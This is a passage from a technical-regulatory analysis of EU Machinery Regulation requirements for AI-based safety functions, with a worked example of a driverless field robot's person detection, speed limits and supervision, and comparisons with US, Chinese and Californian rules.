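According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, industry representatives say the meaning of the entry for built-in systems is not settled. Several associations asked the Commission to postpone the third-party assessment until at least 24 months after its official guide clarifies the matter. ETUC replied that Annex I is clear enough and that nobody knows when the guide will be ready. It also pointed out that notified bodies can obtain accreditation without harmonised standards, by showing that their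 staff are competent and demonstrating their procedure on test models. In its paper, ETUC describes the rule as covering any AI system used in a safety function, which is the broad reading. The July amendments did not include the postponement.

Work on the guide has been slow, and the question is still unsettled. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) attributes the state of the chapter on AI to a "wide variety of positions" and schedules more meetings for June and July. The Commission confirmed to its expert group that even a finished guide would not be binding, so the courts will make the final decision.

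The wording favours the narrow reading, although the purpose favours the broad one. A manufacturer that uses a frozen network in a safety function can reduce its legal risk by asking a notified body for an assessment anyway. Certification takes time and money, but without it the manufacturer would find it hard to explain after a fatal accident why nobody outside the company had examined the system.

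### What test bodies check

A test body needs written criteria. If it tests an assistance system under GS-BAU-70 and uses the 2021 principles for the AI part, the six duties become criteria that the manufacturer has accepted by contract.

Seven test bodies in the DGUV Test network jointly wrote the DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), or GS-IFA-M25. It covers the testing and certification of protection against corruption, which in the Machinery Regulation means accidental or deliberate changes to software, data or connections that could make the machine dangerous. The test can form part of a mandatory or voluntary type-examination. The manufacturer supplies a working sample, a list of all software components and interfaces, and an analysis of possible attacks. The instructions must explain how to identify the installed software version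 and how to read the logs.

This overlaps only slightly with the six duties. On the excavator, the test would check whether somebody could replace version 4.2 of the detector unnoticed, but not how well it detects people. DGUV awards no test mark for passing, because the document contains only the minimum requirements for one aspect of the machine.

Each of the six duties has a part that testers can measure or calculate and a part that they have to judge:

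| Duty | Measured or calculated | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether the machine performs as stated | Whether the stated limits suit the work |
| Safety level | Failure rate of the hardware | Ratings in the risk graph; evidence for the AI component |
| Functional status | Whether each state triggers its signal, and how soon | Whether the operator needs more information, or less |
| Faults and safe state | Diagnostic coverage; stopping distance | Whether the chosen state is the safest one |
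| Interface | Loudness of alarms; response times | Whether the task demands too much attention |
| Override | Whether one press stops the machine, and how fast | How far the design may rely on somebody pressing |

Two testers will agree that an excavator takes 5.2 metres to stop, but they may disagree about whether a worker could get out of its way, and their rating of that can change the required Performance Level. Measurements also need a pass mark, which Annex III seldom provides. For example, it requires a warning to be easy to perceive but does not specify how many operators out of 100 must notice it.

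Manufacturers can turn some judgements into measurements. To test whether a description is unambiguous, they could give it to 20 drivers, present 10 situations and ask whether the system works in each. If six drivers think the system detects people at dusk and 14 do not, the text needs rewriting. Test bodies also try to make their judgements consistent with each other. Europe's notified bodies for machinery agree on "recommendations for use", and in April 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed 16 of them.

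### The state of the harmonised standards

Around 800 harmonised standards supported the old Directive, but they do not carry over automatically. By April 2026 the Commission and the European standards bodies had nearly finished comparing some 670 of them with the Regulation. The Commission intends to cite older standards again with restrictions if they do not cover a new requirement, and it gave AI as an example. A manufacturer could then rely on a standard for the guards and the brakes but not for the AI component.

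*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added more standards to the Directive's list on 7 September 2026, including the 2025 standards for industrial robots and a four-part standard for autonomous farm machinery. It also repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, so these citations last about four and a half months. After that date, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has cited it under the Regulation. In April the Commission called its first decision citing standards under the Regulation a priority, but in July GS-IFA-M25 still described the harmonised standards as being in preparation. The standard for protection against corruption, EN 50742, was due in October.

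The wait will probably be longer for AI. The Commission's January 2025 request to the standards bodies includes AI in safety functions, and the work is to build on the AI Act's standards, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that EU standards take six years on average to set and that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four. Counting from the request, a standard would be ready in January 2031 if it took six years and in January 2029 if it took four, both after the delegated acts have to apply. ISO/IEC TS 22440 may arrive sooner, but a technical specification creates no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts its content in a harmonised standard.

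Without a harmonised standard, the requirements remain binding and the manufacturer has to find another way to show that the machine meets them. This favours large companies, which can afford to develop and defend their own methods.

### The United States and China

In the United States, federal workplace law puts most of the burden on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires them to guard dangerous machines, but manufacturers generally need no approval before selling one. If an earthmoving machine has an obstructed view to the rear, the employer may let it reverse only with an audible alarm or with a worker who signals that the way is clear. The rule is the same for an ordinary beeper and a detector with a neural network. Much of the checking happens after an accident, when manufacturers face claims for damages if a defective machine has injured someone.

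OSHA has tried requiring third-party assessment for one safety technology. Since 1988 it has allowed certain presses to start their stroke when a sensor detects that the operator's hands are clear of the danger zone, but only if an approved third party validates the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on that role, and employers were not using such presses. The EU could get a similar result if too few notified bodies are willing to assess AI.

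China combines licences for certain types of equipment with national standards. Its Special Equipment Safety Law, in force since 2014, requires manufacturers of cranes and of works vehicles such as forklifts to hold a licence. This requirement depends on the type of machine, not on whether its behaviour is learned. For machinery in general, standards labelled GB are mandatory and those labelled GB/T are recommended. The Chinese version of ISO 13849-1 is GB/T 16855.1, so meeting a Performance Level is voluntary in China unless a contract or another rule requires it.

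## A driverless farm machine taken through all six requirements

A driverless machine on farmland must meet all six requirements at once, usually without a fence around it or a worker nearby. Suppose a manufacturer builds a field robot with an AI camera that detects people. The robot carries a 6-metre-wide hoe between rows of crops, and a supervisor oversees it from the farm office. The robot is about the size of one from the German manufacturers Krone and Lemken, which is 5.5 metres long and 3 metres wide. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* describes a field test in which that robot drove at up to 20 km/h.

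The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes farm and forestry tractors that fall under a separate type-approval law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. The hypothetical robot is not type-approved as a tractor, so the Regulation covers both the robot and its hoe. If the hoe were mounted on a type-approved driverless tractor, the Regulation would cover only the hoe, and the tractor and hoe manufacturers would be responsible for the combination under different laws.

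### What KAN expects

Climbing on and off causes at least half of all accidents on manually operated farm machines, according to KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025). A robot without a cab removes most of this climbing and keeps workers away from dust, heat, pesticides and vibration. But the figure does not measure how serious the accidents are, and somebody still has to climb up to clean or repair the robot, so robots would not necessarily halve the harm. Robots also create a new danger for people who have nothing to do with the farm.

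KAN sets these conditions for driverless machines on farmland:

- The manufacturer must define the danger zones completely, allowing for the fact that the public can usually enter them and that another machine may drive in.
- The machine must detect people reliably enough, including children and people with impaired abilities.
- Both conditions apply to the machine together with its implement. If the safety system finds the combination unsafe, it should keep the machine from moving off.
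- Tests must use dummies of adults and children in everyday clothing, in postures that include standing, kneeling and lying.

KAN considers current assistance systems insufficient for this. DGUV Test's procedure for person detection on mobile machinery shows how wide the gap is, because it uses a standing test person and so does not cover someone lying down, such as a walker who has collapsed in the stubble.

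Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French institute for occupational safety research, writes in KAN's *Hochautomatisierte mobile Maschinen* (2025) that the safety of driverless machines still depends heavily on organisational measures, such as clear working areas, signs and training. These measures can work in a warehouse, where the employer decides who comes in, but a farmer cannot train all the passers-by, such as dog walkers, who come near the field.

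### Fencing the field or detecting people

Section 3.3.3 of Annex III requires the manufacturer of a driverless machine either to have it work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or to fit it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The manufacturer must do both where the risk assessment calls for it.

A square field of 10 hectares has a perimeter of almost 1,300 metres, and few farmers would fence it for a robot that may work there for only a few hours. A boundary on the robot's digital map keeps the robot inside the field but doesn't stop people from entering. Even with a real fence, a child could already be inside, asleep among the plants. On open farmland the manufacturer therefore has to rely mainly on detecting people.

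### How well sensors find people in fields

People in fields are hard to detect because plants hide them and because they bend, kneel and lie down. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) names both problems and presents 76,000 labelled images of people for testing detectors on farmland. Distance makes detection harder still. *Enhancing Instance Segmentation in Agriculture* warns that a network may miss people who fill less than about 10 by 10 pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 53-degree field of view, a head showing 20 centimetres above the crop is only 10 pixels tall at about 38 metres.

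Lidar has a similar limit. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), a study of search and rescue, a high-resolution lidar put an average of 135 points on a person 5 to 10 metres away, but only 9 on a person at 25 to 30 metres. Nine points could as easily be a bush. Adding a colour camera and a thermal camera raised average precision by 17 to 23 percentage points over lidar alone at every distance. (Average precision is a score that rewards finding people and penalises false detections.)

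Dust can defeat a camera altogether. Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller (2023), in *RB-Dust*, photographed a person standing beside the track of a tractor that was working dry soil, and ran a standard detection network on the pictures. A perfect score is 1:

| Distance | Light dust | Medium dust | Heavy dust | Heavy dust, after image correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
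| 20 m | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 30 m | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Each score rests on only five pictures, which may be why the network did better in light dust at 30 metres than at 20. The network had learned from everyday photographs, and training it on dusty ones might help. But training would not let the camera see through "heavy" dust, which hid the person almost completely.

Lidar may work better in dust. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports that dust returns weak signals, while a mannequin behind the dust cloud remained visible in stronger ones. Discarding the weak signals removes false obstacles but could also hide a person in dark clothing that reflects little light, so the manufacturer has to test with such clothing.

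### The highest safe speed

The robot must be able to stop within the distance at which it dependably detects a person. Let *D* be that distance minus a margin of 1 metre. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed, with *t* again the delay and *a* the deceleration, gives

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*.

Suppose the delay is 0.5 seconds and the robot, with its hoe, slows by 1 metre per second every second on the worst ground the manufacturer allows. With invented detection ranges, the limits are:

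| Person | Dependable range | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult standing on bare soil | 25 m | 23 km/h |
| Adult kneeling on bare soil | 13 m | 16 km/h |
| Child lying on bare soil | 7 m | 10.8 km/h |
| Child lying among plants 40 cm high | 3 m | 5.6 km/h |
| Anyone in heavy dust | 0 m | 0 km/h |

The robot's speed limit on bare soil is 10.8 km/h because a person could be lying in its path. It would detect a standing adult in time at twice that speed, but to drive at 20 km/h it would need to detect a person in any posture from 19 metres away.

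A heavier implement lowers the speed limit. If it cuts the deceleration to 0.7, the robot may drive no faster than 9 km/h on bare soil. The control system therefore has to identify the implement before it sets the speed, which is one practical reason KAN demands that manufacturers assess the robot and implement together.

The detection distance also has to allow for people moving. At 10.8 km/h the robot takes 3.5 seconds to stop, and a child running towards it at 3 metres per second covers 10.5 metres in that time, which brings the required detection distance to 17.5 metres. The robot also needs sensors at the sides. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) cites a hazard analysis of a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, in which the riskiest situation was a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the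 robot changed rows.

Driving more slowly also gives the safety controls more cycles to process sensor data, according to *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025). At half the speed, the camera takes twice as many pictures per metre, but a child hidden behind a leaf in one picture is probably still hidden in the next.

### Whether the camera may count as protection

These speeds are safe only if the camera meets the reliability required of a safety function. The robot can kill and moves faster than 1 metre per second, so the risk graph requires PL d in a field that people seldom enter and PL e beside a busy footpath.

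Farmland is easier than a building site in one respect, because the robot rarely meets anybody. If a person is in its path once every 1,000 hours and the camera misses one person in 1,000, the robot fails dangerously once in a million hours, which is the upper limit for PL d. Demonstrating that miss rate would take about 3,000 independent trials without a miss for each posture and kind of crop, which is a lot of work but possible. However, hardly anyone has counted how often people cross fields. The calculation also partly counts the rarity of visits twice, because the risk graph has already lowered the required level to account for it.

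A manufacturer without this proof can use the camera only to slow the robot down and use a certified conventional sensor, such as a safety radar, to stop it. This protects a standing adult, but if nobody has shown that the radar detects a child lying among plants, the manufacturer still needs a fence or a much lower speed. With a soft bumper that yields by 30 centimetres and brakes that act within 0.1 seconds of contact, the robot could drive at about 2.4 km/h. Hoeing 10 hectares would then take almost 7 hours instead of 1.5. Some farmers might accept that because they don't pay a driver, but a bumper sensitive enough to react to a child may also react to stiff stalks.

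ISO 18497, the international standard for the safety of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery, does not settle the matter. KAN calls the level of safety in the current edition, from 2024, unsatisfactory for worker protection, but does not list the shortcomings. The European Commission nevertheless cited the standard in September 2026, but only under the old Directive, so the citation lapses on 20 January 2027.

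### The six duties on the robot

With the speed and the sensors settled, the manufacturer might meet the duties like this:

| Duty | On the field robot |
|---|---|
| Description | Speed limits for each crop height and implement; no work in heavy dust |
| Safety level | Radar or proven camera at PL d; only fields without busy footpaths |
| Functional status | The supervisor sees position, next action, implement and reason for any stop; signs warn walkers to keep away |
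| Faults and safe state | Brakes on, hoe still, spray valves closed |
| Interface | One list of robots that need help, with the pictures that led to each stop |
| Override | Stop buttons on all sides and in the office; restarting needs a key or a login |

For the description, *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) offers a framework for specifying the conditions in which a farm machine may work. In *REDA* (2022), Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues developed a method for validating person-detection sensors under changing outdoor conditions. The manufacturer needs such a method because a single test on a clear day covers only the easiest row of the speed table.

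Walkers and the supervisor need different information. A green light that comes on when the robot detects someone would tempt children to test it, and they might trust it in a crop where detection works poorly. A sign legible from 20 metres would not imply that the robot will detect them.

The camera lens will get dirty every day. *ICRA 2025* (2025), an interview from MIRMI, the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, describes a monitor that detects dirt, raindrops or fog on a tractor's camera so that the machine can respond. In the safe state, the hoe should stay where it is, because raising or lowering it could injure someone caught beside the blades.

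### Where the duties conflict

A sensitive detector protects people but also stops the robot for birds, dust and tall weeds. Suppose one supervisor oversees 10 robots, each robot stops needlessly once an hour, and it takes 4 minutes to study the pictures and restart it. The supervisor is then busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If the manufacturer makes the detector more sensitive and the false stops double, the supervisor has 80 minutes of work every hour and will have to look less carefully or leave robots idle. After 80 false stops in a day, none of them caused by a person, the supervisor will probably click "restart" quickly, so the extra sensitivity may not protect anyone.

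The manufacturer can limit the number of robots per supervisor, but that reduces the savings. It can also have the robot slow down first and continue by itself once the obstacle has moved away. However, if the robot has merely lost sight of a person, it must stay where it is.

Dust can obscure the working area for both the robot and the supervisor. Hoeing dry soil raises a cloud, the robot stops because it can no longer detect people, and the supervisor is not allowed to restart it without a view of the working area. When the air clears, the robot drives on and raises another cloud. A light tailwind can keep the dust around it the whole time. An accurate operating limit, "no work in heavy dust", may rule out many of the dry days when farmers want to hoe.

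The robot can get stuck where mobile coverage is weak, because it is not allowed to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. If it stops in a hollow without reception, nobody can order it out remotely, so someone has to drive to the field. The manufacturer can map reception beforehand and keep the robot out of areas with poor coverage, or add a local radio mast.

The size of the dead spot the robot can cross depends on how long a gap counts as inactivity. At 3 metres per second, a 2-second limit lets it cross a dead spot 6 metres wide, and a 10-second limit lets it cross one 30 metres wide. The Regulation gives no figure, but it defines the supervisory function as "non permanent" surveillance, which suggests that a short gap is acceptable. During a gap, the robot's own safety functions keep working, but the supervisor cannot stop it for a hazard that those functions have missed.

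A manufacturer might try to do without a supervisor, since Section 3.2.4 requires the supervisory function only "where relevant" and CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, describes it as a possibility. For a robot working around the public, this would be a poor solution to the coverage problem, because nobody would learn that the machine was blocking a footpath.

### One maker's change of sensors

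According to SICK's *From dust to trust* (2025), dust, rain, fog and birds set off the optical sensors on Robotti, a field robot made by the Danish company Agrointelli. An operator had to restart the robot by hand after each false stop. Agrointelli replaced the optical sensors with a safety radar from SICK that monitors two zones. The robot slows down when the radar detects something in the outer zone and makes an emergency stop when it detects something in the inner one. A bracket prevents users from tampering with the radar. The radar already had safety approval, whereas Agrointelli had needed to develop its own evaluation software and safety concept for the optical sensors.

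SICK, which sells the radar, says false stops have become rarer but gives no figures. The product manager at Agrointelli says the radar detects humans and other large obstacles while ignoring plants. This makes it easier for the machine to be sensitive to obstacles and still get its work done, but it also makes a small child lying still among plants the most important case to test, and SICK reports no results for it.

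### California's rules on driverless tractors

California avoids most of these design questions by requiring a person at the machine. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* requires every self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power to have an operator at the controls. If a furrow guides the machine, the operator may walk beside it, within 10 feet of the controls and at no more than 2 mph. A supervisor in an office does not meet the rule either way. At 2 mph, the invented robot would stop within 0.9 metres of the brake command.

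Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, thinks the rule clearly covers self-driving tractors, even though it does not mention them. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the rules, recorded this view in its proceedings on a petition from the tractor maker Monarch. The board rejected that petition in 2022, as it had rejected another in 2019. A later Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*.

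An advisory committee then found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident statistics do not separate them from ordinary ones. The board's staff described four options:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines among people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during tests
- have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
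- leave the rule as it is for now

Farm groups objected that approvals would overwhelm the agency and that start-ups could not survive the wait. Labour representatives wanted better data first. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that the rule prevents anyone from collecting such data on Californian farms. That is only partly true, because companies can apply for an experimental exemption. The board had been waiting for results from Monarch's exemption, but Monarch laid off its workforce in November 2025. By the end of August 2026 the board had not formally proposed a new rule.

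Six driverless robots, each weighing about 400 kilograms, treat vines with ultraviolet light at night near Hopland. A person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner believes the rule would not apply in a field without employees, because such a field is not a workplace. Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this interpretation.

California's rule protects employees, whereas KAN starts from the fact that anyone may be in the field. As the commissioner reads it, the operator rule would not prevent the invented robot from hoeing an "empty" Californian field even if the robot could not detect a child. In the European Union, the robot would need a fence or a detection system, but it would not need anyone on board. If European manufacturers recorded every stop and near miss, they could supply some of the evidence the Californian board lacks. But records from fields where people only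 occasionally walk would be of little use in judging the risk to crews who pick fruit beside the machine all day.
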